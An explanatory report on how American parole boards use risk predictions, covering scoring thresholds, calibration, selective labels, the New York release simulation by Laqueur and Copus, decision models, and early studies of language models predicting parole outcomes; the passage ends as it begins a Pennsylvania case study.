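# Advisory and decisive uses of risk predictions in parole decisions

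## How parole boards decide and where a risk score can enter

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the end of the sentence, under conditions and supervision in the community. It is discretionary if a board chooses whom to release and when. Discretionary parole usually goes with an indeterminate sentence, in which the court sets a range, such as 15 years to life, and the board later chooses the release point within it. American parole boards are small, and in most states the governor appoints their members, called commissioners. In *The Future of Parole Release*, Rhine, Petersilia and Reitz (2016) counted 340 members in 46 states, who granted parole about 187,000 times in 2013. Rhine and his colleagues regard the release decision as a kind of sentencing, because it determines how severe the punishment turns out to be.

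Many boards also look at a risk score, a number or level showing a prisoner's predicted chance of a new arrest, conviction or return to prison. *Promoting Equity in the Parole Hearing Process* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2023) cites a 2015 survey in which a majority of boards reported using some form of risk assessment, though the form varied widely. Boards can also have different rules for using the score. Commissioners may be free to ignore it, or they may have to justify departing from it. Under some designs, the score can decide a case when no majority of commissioners agrees.

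### From the eligibility date to the next hearing

Parole procedures vary between states but share the same basic steps. When a prisoner reaches an eligibility date, staff assemble a file, and a panel of commissioners reads it, interviews the prisoner and votes. Prisoners who are granted parole are released under supervision, and those who are denied get a date for their next hearing.

*Section 259-i* of the New York Executive Law (2025) requires an interview at least a month before the first date on which a prisoner can be paroled, and the prisoner does not have to apply. By then the file contains the prisoner's criminal history, record of conduct and programmes in prison, release plan and risk score, as well as any statement from the victim. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, recount that the legislature amended the parole law in 2011 to shift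 the board's attention from the original crime towards rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and that the board then adopted COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool.

Under the statutory test, the panel must consider whether there is a reasonable probability that the prisoner will stay at liberty without breaking the law, whether release is compatible with the welfare of society, and whether release would play down the seriousness of the crime so much that it undermines respect for law. A risk score bears directly on the first question, perhaps on the second, and hardly at all on the third.

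*Parole release interview*, a section of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, calls for a panel of at least two commissioners. *Parole* (Kintz, 2025), a chapter of a legal manual for prisoners, describes how such a panel works. One commissioner reviews the release plan in detail, while the others receive a summary and generally defer to that commissioner. The prisoner may not bring a lawyer. The panel typically decides as soon as the prisoner leaves the room. If it denies parole, it must give the prisoner detailed written reasons within two weeks and a new hearing within 24 months.

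A panel of three commissioners can always reach a majority for or against release, but a panel of two can split evenly. In the case behind *Matter of Rabenbauer*, a New York court decision, one of three commissioners dissented, and the panel still denied parole and set a 24-month wait. Laqueur and Copus, citing a 2021 report by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, note that staff shortages in New York led to caseloads that at times exceeded 1,000 per commissioner and to two-member panels that deadlocked. A board's voting rule can determine the result of an even split. According to the Pennsylvania Parole Board's *Decision Makers*, a two-member panel needs two "yes" votes to grant release for one group of offences, so a single "no" prevents it from doing so.

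California's Board of Parole Hearings deals mainly with people serving indeterminate terms, typically for severe crimes such as murder, who can leave prison only if the board finds them suitable. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a commissioner meets the prisoner five years before the first hearing to explain what the board will look for. The prisoner has a right to a lawyer, at the state's expense if necessary. About four months before the hearing, a psychologist employed by the board generally interviews the prisoner and rates the prisoner's risk of violence as low, moderate or high.

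The psychologist sets that level by judgment rather than by adding up points. The main tool is the HCR-20, a structured guide to factors that research has associated with violence, such as substance use and violent attitudes. The psychologist decides how much weight to give each factor and may use other information. A senior psychologist then reviews the result. The Legislative Analyst's Office objects that some of the factors, such as a prisoner's insight into his own behaviour, are inherently subjective. If so, a commissioner who defers to the level is partly deferring to the psychologist's judgment.

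In California, one appointed commissioner and one deputy, a civil servant, usually hold the hearing. Laqueur and Venancio studied more than 8,000 transcripts from 2011 to 2014 in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*. They report that hearings typically last two to three hours and that the commissioners deliberate in private. If the two disagree, a majority of the board's 21 appointed commissioners reviews the case. In 2021 the board held 4,188 hearings and granted release in 34 percent of them. After a denial, the next hearing follows in 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 years. The governor can reverse a grant in murder cases. Governor Davis reversed about 95 percent of such grants in 2003, and Governor Brown about 14 percent in 2015.

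The legal question in California is also narrower than in New York. The state's supreme court has held that suitability depends on whether the prisoner would now pose an unreasonable risk of danger to the public, and that the heinousness of the crime cannot justify a denial unless it is clearly connected to present danger. A risk level is therefore relevant to nearly the whole question. But commissioners can still deny release to a prisoner with a low level, because they need only "some evidence" of danger and may weigh the evidence as they see fit.

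### How points become a risk level

Parole prediction as a working method began in Illinois. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, a history of the field, credits the idea to a 1923 paper by Hornell Hart and its first application to the sociologist Ernest Burgess. In a 1928 study, Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons and compared 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality, with what happened on parole. A parolee earned one point for each item on which his category had a below-average violation rate, so more points meant better prospects.

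Burgess then grouped the parolees by points and calculated each group's violation rate. His published table covers 1,000 men. The violation rate was 1.5 percent among the 68 men with 16 to 21 points, 43.9 percent among the 287 with 7 to 9 points, and 76 percent among the 25 with 2 to 4 points. Schuessler compares this to how a life insurer tabulates past deaths by age and projects the rates forward.

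Most current instruments still follow this pattern closely. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, finds that most use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Whatever the method, the raw result is a probability or a point total, and someone has to divide the range of possible results into risk levels.

Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 10 points, with more points for higher risk. A prisoner gets 2 points for being under 25, 3 for several earlier convictions and 1 for an earlier return to prison from parole, for a total of 6. If the designers label scores of 4 to 6 "moderate" and scores of 7 or more "high", he is "moderate". One more point would make him "high", even if it came from a clerical error in his record. The table applies this scale to 100 invented prisoners, all of whom were released and followed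 for three years.

| Points | Level | Prisoners | Arrested within three years | Not arrested | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Low | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| 4–6 | Moderate | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| 7–10 | High | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| All | | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

A real board could not fill in such a table for everyone it considered for parole, because it learns whether people reoffend only if it releases them. This gap in the data is known as selective labels.

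A cut-off is the score at or above which the prediction is "arrest" rather than "no arrest". With the cut-off at 7 points, the prediction is "arrest" for the 30 prisoners in the high level. Eighteen of them are arrested, and the other 12, who are not, are false positives. Of the 70 prisoners below the cut-off, 22 are arrested, and these are false negatives. Lowering the cut-off to 4 points for the same prisoners reduces the false negatives from 22 to 6 but raises the false positives from 12 to 36.

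Calculation alone cannot show which cut-off is correct, because the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The cut-off at 7 produces fewer mistakes in total, 34 against 42 for the cut-off at 4. Predicting that nobody will be arrested produces 40, which is also fewer than the cut-off at 4. Yet a board that thought one missed arrest much worse than one needless year in prison could reasonably prefer the cut-off at 4. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and whoever makes that choice has already made part of the parole decision.

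In 1949, the sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan compared 22 published prediction tables with a blanket prediction. Schuessler reports that the tables reduced errors by only 16 percent on average, because most prisoners fell into groups whose violation rates were close to the average. The invented scale, with its cut-off at 7, achieves almost the same reduction, 15 percent, by making 34 errors instead of 40.

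Commissioners feel false negatives more than false positives. A false negative is a crime by someone the board released, and it may reach the newspapers. When the board denies parole to someone who would not have reoffended, a false positive, he stays in prison and cannot show that the prediction was wrong. Rhine and colleagues argue that boards therefore lean towards caution, since members face few consequences for holding a prisoner too long but may face disastrous ones if a parolee commits a single terrible crime. They cite Massachusetts, where a parolee killed a police officer in December 2010. After the governor ordered an inquiry, the board's chair and the members who had voted to release the parolee resigned.

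A risk percentage describes a group that the prisoner resembles in the respects the scale records, and no choice of cut-off can show exactly which members of that group will reoffend. In the invented group, 40 in 100 will reoffend, but the figure doesn't identify which 40. Similarly, 16 of the 40 prisoners at the moderate level will be arrested, but all 40 carry the same label. A panel that denies parole to all of them holds 24 people who would not have been arrested, while releasing all of them leads to 16 arrests. Commissioners may try to tell the two groups apart by other means, such as the interview or the release plan, and whether they succeed is an empirical question.

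Calibration is the match between predicted and observed rates. The scale is well calibrated if, among new prisoners with a predicted risk of 40 percent, about 40 percent are later arrested. Calibration is valuable in a risk score, but it is not enough. A scale that assigned a 40 percent risk to each of the 100 prisoners would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole but useless for choosing between them.

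A prediction table's calibration can also worsen over time. Illinois revised its table in 1938, and the sociologist Michael Hakeem later checked it against 1,108 people paroled in 1939 and 1940. According to Schuessler, observed violation rates were consistently lower than the table predicted, by about 13 percent on average. Conditions on parole had changed since the revision. Ohlin found the same problem in a larger sample and proposed correcting the table every year using the latest cohort's first twelve months on parole. A board using such an outdated table would have overestimated nearly every prisoner's risk, even if the table still ranked prisoners accurately.

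### Four places for a score

The rule for using a risk score establishes who can prevent the score from determining the outcome of a parole decision. The score can be accurate or poor under any such rule.

| Design | What the score does | Who can stop it from determining the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Commissioners see it and may depart from it without giving reasons | The commissioners, by their ordinary vote |
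| Follow-or-explain rule | Commissioners must follow the recommendation or state reasons for departing from it | The commissioners, provided that they give reasons |
| Vote | It counts alongside the commissioners' votes | Enough commissioners voting together to outnumber it; on a panel of two, both |
| Gate | A score above or below a cut-off settles whether the prisoner is considered or released at all | No commissioner, unless the rule allows an exception; otherwise only someone who can correct the score or change the rule |

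In the first two designs, the commissioners make the final decision. The vote and the gate are decisive uses because under either one the score can determine the outcome without a majority of commissioners agreeing to it.

Most parole boards in the United States have adopted guidelines, risk tools or similar instruments, which Rhine and colleagues describe as "advisory only in reach". A follow-or-explain rule requires a board to give reasons for departing from the instrument, as the federal guidelines built on the Salient Factor Score once did. In New York, *Parole release decision-making*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires the board to be "guided by" the risk scores. If the board departs from them to deny release, it must name the scale concerned and give an individualised reason, but the provision requires no such explanation when the board releases someone whose scores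 are high.

A score used as a third vote alongside two commissioners would settle all the deadlocks that trouble two-member panels, but would have no effect when the commissioners agree. A score used as a gate applies earlier, possibly before any commissioner has opened the file. Louisiana's law, for example, makes a low score a condition of being considered for parole. A gate could also favour the prisoner, if a low score led to release without a hearing.

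These labels describe a score's formal power, which can differ from its actual influence. If a panel releases every low-risk prisoner and denies every high-risk prisoner, year after year, the score decides in practice, even if it is formally advisory. Under New York's division of labour, for example, a score could gain this influence by swaying the one commissioner who reads the file, if the others defer to that commissioner. Conversely, a follow-or-explain rule constrains commissioners little more than advice would if they can satisfy it with a stock sentence.

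However, agreement between a score and a decision doesn't prove that the score influenced the decision. Commissioners read the same criminal record from which the score is built, and they may reach the same answer without looking at the score. Measuring a score's effect requires comparing decisions made with it to decisions made without it. Researchers have made more of these comparisons for bail and sentencing, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and that judges often override them.

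## What the model predicts and how well

Designers train outcome models on what people did after release and decision models on the parole board's past rulings. A score of 0.3 from an outcome model means that about three in ten people with a similar record had a new arrest, which a commissioner could take as a fairly good sign. The same score from a decision model means that the board granted parole to about three in ten such people, so it predicts a denial. The two kinds of model also make errors for different reasons, so people need to know what a model predicts to judge how much weight its predictions deserve.

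### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Designers of an outcome model work much as Burgess did. They start with people whom a board has already released, use facts known at the time of the hearing as predictors, and record who had a new arrest within a fixed period. A fitting procedure then searches for the combination of predictors that best matches the recorded outcomes. Unlike Burgess's method, a modern procedure can give predictors different weights and account for interactions between them, for instance if earlier burglaries matter more for a man of 25 than for a man of 50.

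Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only mixed evidence that machine learning, which is more flexible than older methods, predicts crime better, possibly because the predictors are few and simple. The only machine learning tool they found in use belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board.

A board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a crime, but the records show only whether police arrested him. Police never learn of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on where they look. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, point out that a model trained on arrests of every kind, including those for loitering or drug possession, can produce inflated scores for people from heavily policed areas, which are often disproportionately Black and Latino. They cite an American Civil Liberties Union finding that Black people in the United States are 3.6 times as likely as white people to be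 arrested for marijuana, although the two groups use it at similar rates.

Differences in policing can make predictions of arrest a misleading measure of behaviour, and this error is hard to detect. Suppose two neighbourhoods each receive 100 parolees, and 30 in each use drugs. Police catch half of the users in one neighbourhood and a fifth in the other, so they make 15 arrests in the first and 6 in the second. A model that uses the neighbourhood, or anything correlated with it, will predict a risk of 15 percent for one group and 6 percent for the other, although the same share of each group uses drugs. Testing the model on next year's parolees will not reveal the error, because the same policing will produce the new arrests and the predictions will match them.

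Designers can reduce the problem by predicting a more serious outcome. Laqueur and Copus modelled arrests for violent felonies in New York as well as arrests of any kind. They cite research comparing victim surveys with arrest records, which suggests that the racial gap in arrests for violent crime reflects differences in offending more than differences in detection. However, only about 7 percent of New York parolees have a violent arrest within three years, so the model has fewer examples to learn from.

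Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, and they include failure to comply with parole conditions among these. But parole officers, like police, use discretion, and *Machines Finding Injustice* warns that if they penalise Black men more often for technical violations, a model that counts violations will overstate those men's risk.

Leaving race out of the predictors does not remove the distortion and may worsen it. If biased policing has lengthened the arrest records of Black prisoners, then five earlier arrests indicate less about a Black man's future conduct than about a white man's, and a model without race as a predictor will overstate the Black man's risk. Laqueur and Copus included race in their New York model partly for this reason. The state's board is not allowed to consider race, so they also ran the model without it and got similar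 estimates.

### How accurate the tools are

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the previous section's invented example, 40 of the 100 prisoners had a new arrest and 60 did not, which makes 2,400 possible pairs of one person from each group. The scale's labels of low, moderate and high rank 1,620 of these pairs correctly, counting each tie as half, so the AUC is 0.675.

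Real instruments do about as well, though most of the figures that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect come from outside parole. A 2021 review of six instruments used in bail decisions found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A 2022 review of nine instruments used in sentencing found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82, but in studies of more than 500 people the range was 0.57 to 0.75. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries reported averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. The company behind COMPAS describes 0.70 to 0.75 as "good", but an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 still ranks a person who reoffends and one who doesn't in the wrong order three times in ten.

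The AUC measures only ranking, so it would stay the same if a tool doubled everyone's predicted risk. Checking calibration would reveal the error, but very few validation studies report it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence is too weak to show which instruments are most reliable or how any of them would perform outside the setting where it was tested. The 2021 bail review covered 11 studies and found broadly comparable validity across racial groups, although three of the studies found lower validity for defendants of colour.

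Whether such accuracy is good enough depends on how well the people whom the tool would advise or replace judge risk, and the best evidence on this comes from bail decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. In simulations, basing releases on their algorithm cut crime, which they measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations of a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, were needlessly harsh and misclassified defendants more often than judges did. One algorithm can outperform judges while another does worse, so a parole board can't infer the accuracy of its own instrument from results for a different one.

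### Why the people who stay in prison matter

All these figures are less reliable because outcomes are missing for the people whom the board kept in prison, a problem known as selective labels. Boards don't release people at random, so the missing outcomes bias the figures.

Suppose 100 prisoners have the same score. Fifty of them have a job and a home waiting, which the commissioners learn at the interview but which is not among the model's predictors. If all 100 were released, 30 percent of these 50 men would have a new arrest, compared with 50 percent of the other 50, who have nothing arranged, so the true rate for the whole group is 40 percent. The board sensibly releases 40 of the men with a job and a home and 10 of the others. Twelve of the 40 and 5 of the 10 have a new arrest, so the rate among the men released is 17 out of 50, or 34 percent.

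The designers have only these 50 outcomes, so the model predicts 34 percent for everyone with that score. But the 50 men still in prison are mostly the unsettled ones, and 23 of them, or 46 percent, would have been arrested again if released. The model's prediction is 12 percentage points too low for them, but it would appear perfectly calibrated in a test on parolees. An analyst might then accuse the board of holding men no more dangerous than those it released, when the commissioners had noticed something missing from the data.

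The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If commissioners deny parole because a crime was horrifying, and men who committed such crimes rarely reoffend, the model will overstate the risk of the men in prison.

Bail researchers can partly solve the problem when courts assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can observe how some of the people whom strict judges would have jailed behave when lenient judges release them. This works less well for parole, where even lenient commissioners deny most prisoners. If the most lenient commissioner grants 40 percent of cases, the method provides no direct evidence about the remaining 60 percent. Laqueur and Copus could not use it in New York because their data did not identify the commissioners.

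### The New York simulation

Laqueur and Copus wanted to measure how far New York's parole board was from releasing the people least likely to reoffend. They linked hearings from the board's online calendar to the state's arrest records and restricted the study to Black, Hispanic and white men. Between 2012 and 2015, 19,713 of these men had hearings, and they trained the model on the 4,168 whom the board released.

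The model used 91 predictors, including age, sentence length, time in prison, type of prison, race and a detailed arrest history. They did not include disciplinary records, release plans or COMPAS scores, so the commissioners had a good deal of information that the model lacked. The model was fitted with Super Learner, which tests several prediction methods on people left out of their training and combines the methods in the proportions that predict best. Each parolee's prediction came from a version of the model trained without that person's data.

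The model's AUC was 0.79 for any arrest within three years and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest, and its predictions for parolees were well calibrated. The men the board released and the men it denied had similar distributions of predicted risk. Either the board was paying little attention to risk, or it was responding to signs of risk not reflected in the 91 variables.

To find out which, Laqueur and Copus made three checks. One looked at 3,642 men who were denied parole and had another hearing before the end of 2015. If hidden facts had counted against these men, the board should have released fewer of them the next time than their records suggested. Based on the records, a model of the board's decisions estimated that the men had an average 20 percent chance of parole at the earlier hearing. The board granted parole to 24 percent of them at the later one. This is reassuring but indirect,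 since prisoners may improve in two years and the comparison measures the board's behaviour, not the men's.

A more informative test used 6,784 men who were never granted parole and left prison when their sentences ended. The model was not trained on data from these men, but it still ranked their risk fairly well, with AUCs of 0.72 for any arrest and 0.68 for violent arrest. It predicted their overall arrest rate accurately but underestimated their violent arrest rate, predicting 9 percent when the actual rate was 11.7 percent, or 30 percent higher. The men typically left about nine months after their last hearing, so their risk had little time to change.

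However, this check leaves out men without a maximum sentence, such as those serving 15 years to life. Their sentences have no end date, so they cannot be among the 6,784. These men made up more than a quarter of the parolees, and boards often hesitate most over their cases. Only 13 percent of those the board released were arrested again within three years, but this figure, too, covers only people whom commissioners had selected.

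The remaining check used a change in 2017. After critical press coverage, the governor appointed six new commissioners that year, and the release rate rose from an average of about 20 percent to 31 percent. Some of the 1,998 men released that year would probably have stayed in prison under the earlier board. The model predicted that 15 percent would have a new arrest within a year, and 17.6 percent did. If the whole error came from the additional releases, which were about a third of the total, those men's risk was roughly 50 percent higher than predicted. The model correctly predicted the rate of violent arrests, 3 percent.

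Selective labels therefore biased the model, by up to about 50 percent on these checks. Laqueur and Copus allowed for a bias twice as large by repeating their calculations assuming that everyone denied parole had double the predicted risk.

The simulation ranks all the prisoners by predicted risk and releases them in order, starting with the lowest. It can stop at the board's actual release rate, which shows how low the arrest rate could have been, or continue until the arrest rate reaches the level observed under the board, which shows how many more people the board could have released. The results for 2015 are as follows.

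| | Any arrest within three years, at the board's release rate | Violent felony arrest, at the board's release rate | Release rate, at the board's arrest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the board achieved | 33% | 6% | 20% |
| Ranking by risk, if the predictions are accurate | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| Ranking by risk, if the risk of those denied is double the prediction | 17% | 3% | 49% |

Even on the pessimistic assumption, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. By 2018 it was granting parole in 43 percent of cases, which left less room for improvement, but the release rate could still have been almost 50 percent higher on the same assumption.

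The arrest rate is the share of released people who have a new arrest, so if the rate stays the same, the number of arrests grows with the number of releases. Of every 1,000 prisoners considered, the board released about 200, and 66 of them had a new arrest. Releasing 490 at the same arrest rate would mean about 162 arrests. Some of the difference is timing, because most prisoners get out eventually and some will then reoffend. But the finding does not mean that the board could double releases with no additional crime. Laqueur and Copus predict that even releasing everyone would have raised the three-year arrest rate only from 31 to 35 percent, so the number of arrests can rise a lot while the rate barely changes. Comparing outcomes at a fixed release rate avoids this problem, and in that comparison the ranking cuts the arrest rate by about half even on the pessimistic assumption.

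The simulation also assumes that preventing arrests is the only purpose of denying parole. This can lead to what economists call omitted payoff bias, in which an analyst counts a decision as a mistake because it served an aim the analysis left out. New York's law requires commissioners to consider respect for law as well as risk, and they appear to do so. Among parolees convicted of second-degree murder, about 1 percent had a new arrest for a violent offence, against almost 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Murderers made up a larger share of grants (18 percent) than of denials (13 percent), but a board concerned only with risk would have released far more of them. Laqueur and Copus suspect that the board was influenced by retribution or fear of a political backlash. They accept that their estimates are partly a judgment on the law, which allows the board to weigh such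 things.

A further assumption is that nothing else would change if the ranking determined who was released. Two or four times as many parolees would need supervision and housing, and if these were in short supply, past arrest rates might not hold. Prisoners might also change their behavior. In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus imagine a man who would have postponed his hearing because he rightly expected commissioners to find him unsuitable, but who goes ahead after learning that his risk score is low. The model was not trained on people like him, because in the past they postponed their hearings, so it will underestimate his risk.

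The study's claim about race has the same basis. From 2012 to 2015, the board granted parole to 22 percent of white men, 19 percent of Hispanic men and 18 percent of Black men. Laqueur and Copus estimate that ranking by risk could have equalised these rates while holding arrest rates constant and releasing at most 1 percent fewer people than a ranking without the equal-rates condition. This is encouraging because it suggests that equal release rates need not reduce safety much. It does not establish that the board discriminated, and Laqueur and Copus do not infer that it did. Equal release rates are only one standard of fairness. Another is equal false positive rates, and when arrest rates differ between groups, a score generally cannot meet all the usual standards at once. If equal release rates required a separate cut-off for each race, the board could not lawfully use those cut-offs.

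The simulation applies a fully decisive rule, under which everyone below the cut-off leaves prison and everyone above it stays, without an interview or a vote. Laqueur and Copus do not propose such a rule, and they take no position on whether algorithms should guide parole decisions. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023), an account of the study from Laqueur's university, describes the algorithm as a way to diagnose problems in the present system. The figures are best understood as an estimate of how much parole decisions could have been improved. They cannot show what would happen if commissioners saw the scores and remained free to disagree, and New York's commissioners already had COMPAS scores in the years when this gap arose.

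### Predicting the board instead of the prisoner

A decision model predicts the ruling, so it avoids the problems of both arrests and selective labels. Laqueur and Copus call the method synthetic crowdsourcing. It aims to approximate what would happen if every decision-maker on a court or board judged every case many times, in the morning and the afternoon, after good days and bad ones, and the votes were added up. No board could do this in practice, but a statistical model can imitate it using existing rulings.

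The designers collect records of past hearings, code each grant as 1 and each denial as 0, and train a model to predict the outcome from the facts of the case. They may use any fact that improves the prediction, whether or not commissioners consciously consider it. They leave out incidental circumstances: who heard the case, the time of day, the weather, and the outcomes of the cases just before it.

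Leaving these out makes the model average over them. Suppose Commissioner A grants parole in 90 percent of cases of a certain type, Commissioner B grants it in 40 percent, and each hears half of those cases. A model given the commissioner's name would predict 0.9 or 0.4. Without the name, it predicts 0.65 for every prisoner of that type. This requires that cases be assigned to commissioners at random, or nearly so. If B sat mainly at a prison for men with worse records, part of B's harshness would appear in the model as an effect of the prison.

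Laqueur and Copus interpret the prediction as the share of decision-makers who would reach a given ruling, so 0.65 would mean that 65 percent of commissioners would grant parole. This interpretation may not hold where a panel makes the ruling, because the model then predicts what panels do, and two commissioners who deliberate may not behave like two separate votes. The prediction also measures disagreement only if it reflects commissioners ruling differently on identical cases. A prediction of 0.65 could instead arise because the cases differ in ways that the data omit, such as how the prisoner spoke about his victim, even though all the commissioners would agree on each case. The fewer facts from the hearing the data include, the less safely anyone can treat the prediction as a share of commissioners.

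Parole rulings are predictable enough to make the method feasible. For their check on repeat hearings, Laqueur and Copus modeled the New York board's rulings using almost the same administrative data. The model had an AUC of 0.78 and was well calibrated. *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, applied synthetic crowdsourcing to California parole hearings.

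The main advantage of a decision model is that the outcome it predicts, the board's ruling, is recorded for every hearing, including those that end in denial. Uneven policing cannot distort the measurement of this outcome, although it can still affect the criminal records used as predictors. A decision model also captures aims that an outcome model leaves out. If New York's commissioners deny parole partly to uphold respect for law, their rulings already reflect that aim.

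The disadvantage of predicting the board's rulings is that they include the board's errors. Averaging removes mistakes that commissioners make individually, since a harsh ruling by one offsets a lenient ruling by another, but it preserves mistakes that they all make. The argument for pooling judgments goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each of 21 commissioners independently reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 83 percent of the time. But if a shared misconception about some type of prisoner means each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right just 17 percent of the time.

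In New York, predicted risk of arrest was only weakly related to predicted chance of parole, so a model that predicts the board's decisions would consistently recommend denying parole to many low-risk men. Even without race as a predictor, the model would also tend to reproduce the gap between white and Black release rates if its other predictors were correlated with race.

The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues offers some evidence on the other side. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that a model trained only to imitate judges' bail rulings would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The judges apparently knew something about risk but applied it inconsistently, and imitating them removed the inconsistency. It is uncertain whether parole commissioners' rulings contain as much useful knowledge, since under the law many commissioners have more than risk to consider.

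How much a shared error matters depends on how the prediction is used. Laqueur and Copus proposed using decision models to flag unusual rulings for human review, where a poor prediction wastes some of the reviewers' time. If the prediction counted as a vote on the panel, the same error could keep someone in prison. The prediction would also influence the rulings that designers used to train the next version, so the model would increasingly be trained on the effects of its own predictions.

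### Language models and the trouble with agreement

General-purpose language models fit neither category, since nobody has trained them specifically on parole outcomes or rulings. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a pilot study focused on Israel and published online in January 2026, compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. The models agreed with the human decision in 56 to 68 percent of cases, and their recommendations showed a consistent "rehabilitative bias", to use the study's term.

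Agreement of 56 to 68 percent is unimpressive if the only choice is to grant or deny parole, because coin tosses would agree about half the time. If humans had denied parole in 65 percent of the cases, a program that always printed "deny" would have agreed with them 65 percent of the time.

A model's agreement with human decisions doesn't measure its accuracy, because those decisions may be wrong. Suppose a board decides 100 cases and gets 60 right, and a model agrees with the board in 60 cases. If those are the 60 cases the board got right, the model also avoids the board's 40 mistakes and is right in all 100. If the model instead repeats all 40 mistakes and agrees with only 20 of the correct decisions, it is right in 20. Similarly, "bias" in the pilot means a difference from the human decisions, so leaning towards rehabilitation would be a correction if those decisions were too harsh.

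Related research on sentencing has the same limitation. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared language models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The study used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. This is reasonable where no external fact could show a sentence to be correct, but it measures only closeness to the judges. Low variation does not show that the models' sentences were correct either, because a model can be consistently too severe.

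Parole predictions can be checked against actual rearrests, at least for people who are released. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to estimate each person's risk of rearrest. They compared the answers with those of a conventional machine learning model trained on about 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the conventional model, without being trained for the task.

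The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 113 transcripts, and selective labels remain a problem. Still, the result is plausible because a transcript contains much of what administrative data lack, such as the prisoner's plans and his account of the crime. Commissioners might use this information to distinguish between two men with the same score. GPT-5 also gave a justification for each prediction, but Laqueur and Copus found that these justifications did not reliably explain the predictions. A New York panel that denies parole must give the prisoner detailed written reasons, and it could not safely copy them from the model.

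## Risk scores as non-binding advice

An advisory risk score affects who leaves prison only if commissioners decide some cases differently because they saw it. For parole, the main evidence on whether this happens comes from Pennsylvania, where the board began receiving machine learning forecasts in 2012. Researchers have also studied advisory scores in bail and sentencing, and one of the bail studies is a randomised trial.

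### How a score can change a decision

A risk score can change the result of a hearing only if commissioners see it, believe it and learn something new from it. The case must also be close enough for that information to change the decision.

Commissioners may not see the score, for ordinary practical reasons. Someone has to calculate it from electronic records before the hearing, and in Pennsylvania the data were not always ready in time. Where one commissioner studies the file and the others rely on a summary, they may never look at the score.

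Commissioners who see a score may still distrust it. Pennsylvania's board had long treated a current conviction for a violent crime as a sign of danger. The researchers who built its forecasts found that it was not a useful predictor once they accounted for other information in the file, but the board had not fully accepted this when the forecasts arrived. A commissioner who still thinks the conviction is the best guide will discount a favourable forecast for a man serving time for robbery. The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people rely on a computer's advice and neglect other evidence.

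A trusted score may also be redundant, because designers build it from the same records that commissioners read. An experienced commissioner learns very little from a high score for a 22-year-old man with nine arrests and a string of fights in prison. The score is more informative when the record contains mixed evidence that is hard to weigh.

Finally, new information may not change the outcome. Suppose that a panel is willing to release people whose risk it puts below 35 percent. It estimates one prisoner's risk at 20 percent, sees a score of 30 percent and revises its estimate to 25. It releases him, as it would have done without the score. The score could have made a difference only if the panel's own estimate had been near 35 percent. PBS Wisconsin reported on a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a score may have made a difference. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail from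 a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, while his lawyer asked for release on a signed promise to return. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured release.

Because of these steps, a widely used score can have little effect. Imagine 100 hearings in which the score reaches the panel 90 times and the panel takes it seriously 60 times. In 20 of those 60 cases, the score differs noticeably from the panel's own estimate, and 6 of those 20 are close enough for the difference to matter. If the score leads the panel to deny parole to three of these six prisoners and grant it to the other three, the release rate stays the same. Crime falls only if the three who stay in prison are more dangerous than the three who leave. If those kept in prison each had a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and those released a 20 percent chance, the scores would prevent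 about one arrest per 100 hearings.

New York commissioners had COMPAS scores, but predicted risk was only weakly related to release. The simulation by Laqueur and Copus cannot show which of these steps failed.

### Pennsylvania's three forecasts

In September 2008, after two parolees shot and killed two police officers, the governor of Pennsylvania ordered a review of the state's prisons and parole board. Another parolee committed two murders soon afterwards. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, then paid for a new forecasting tool, and development began in 2010 (Berk, 2016). The criminologist and statistician Richard Berk helped build the forecasts that he evaluates in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*.

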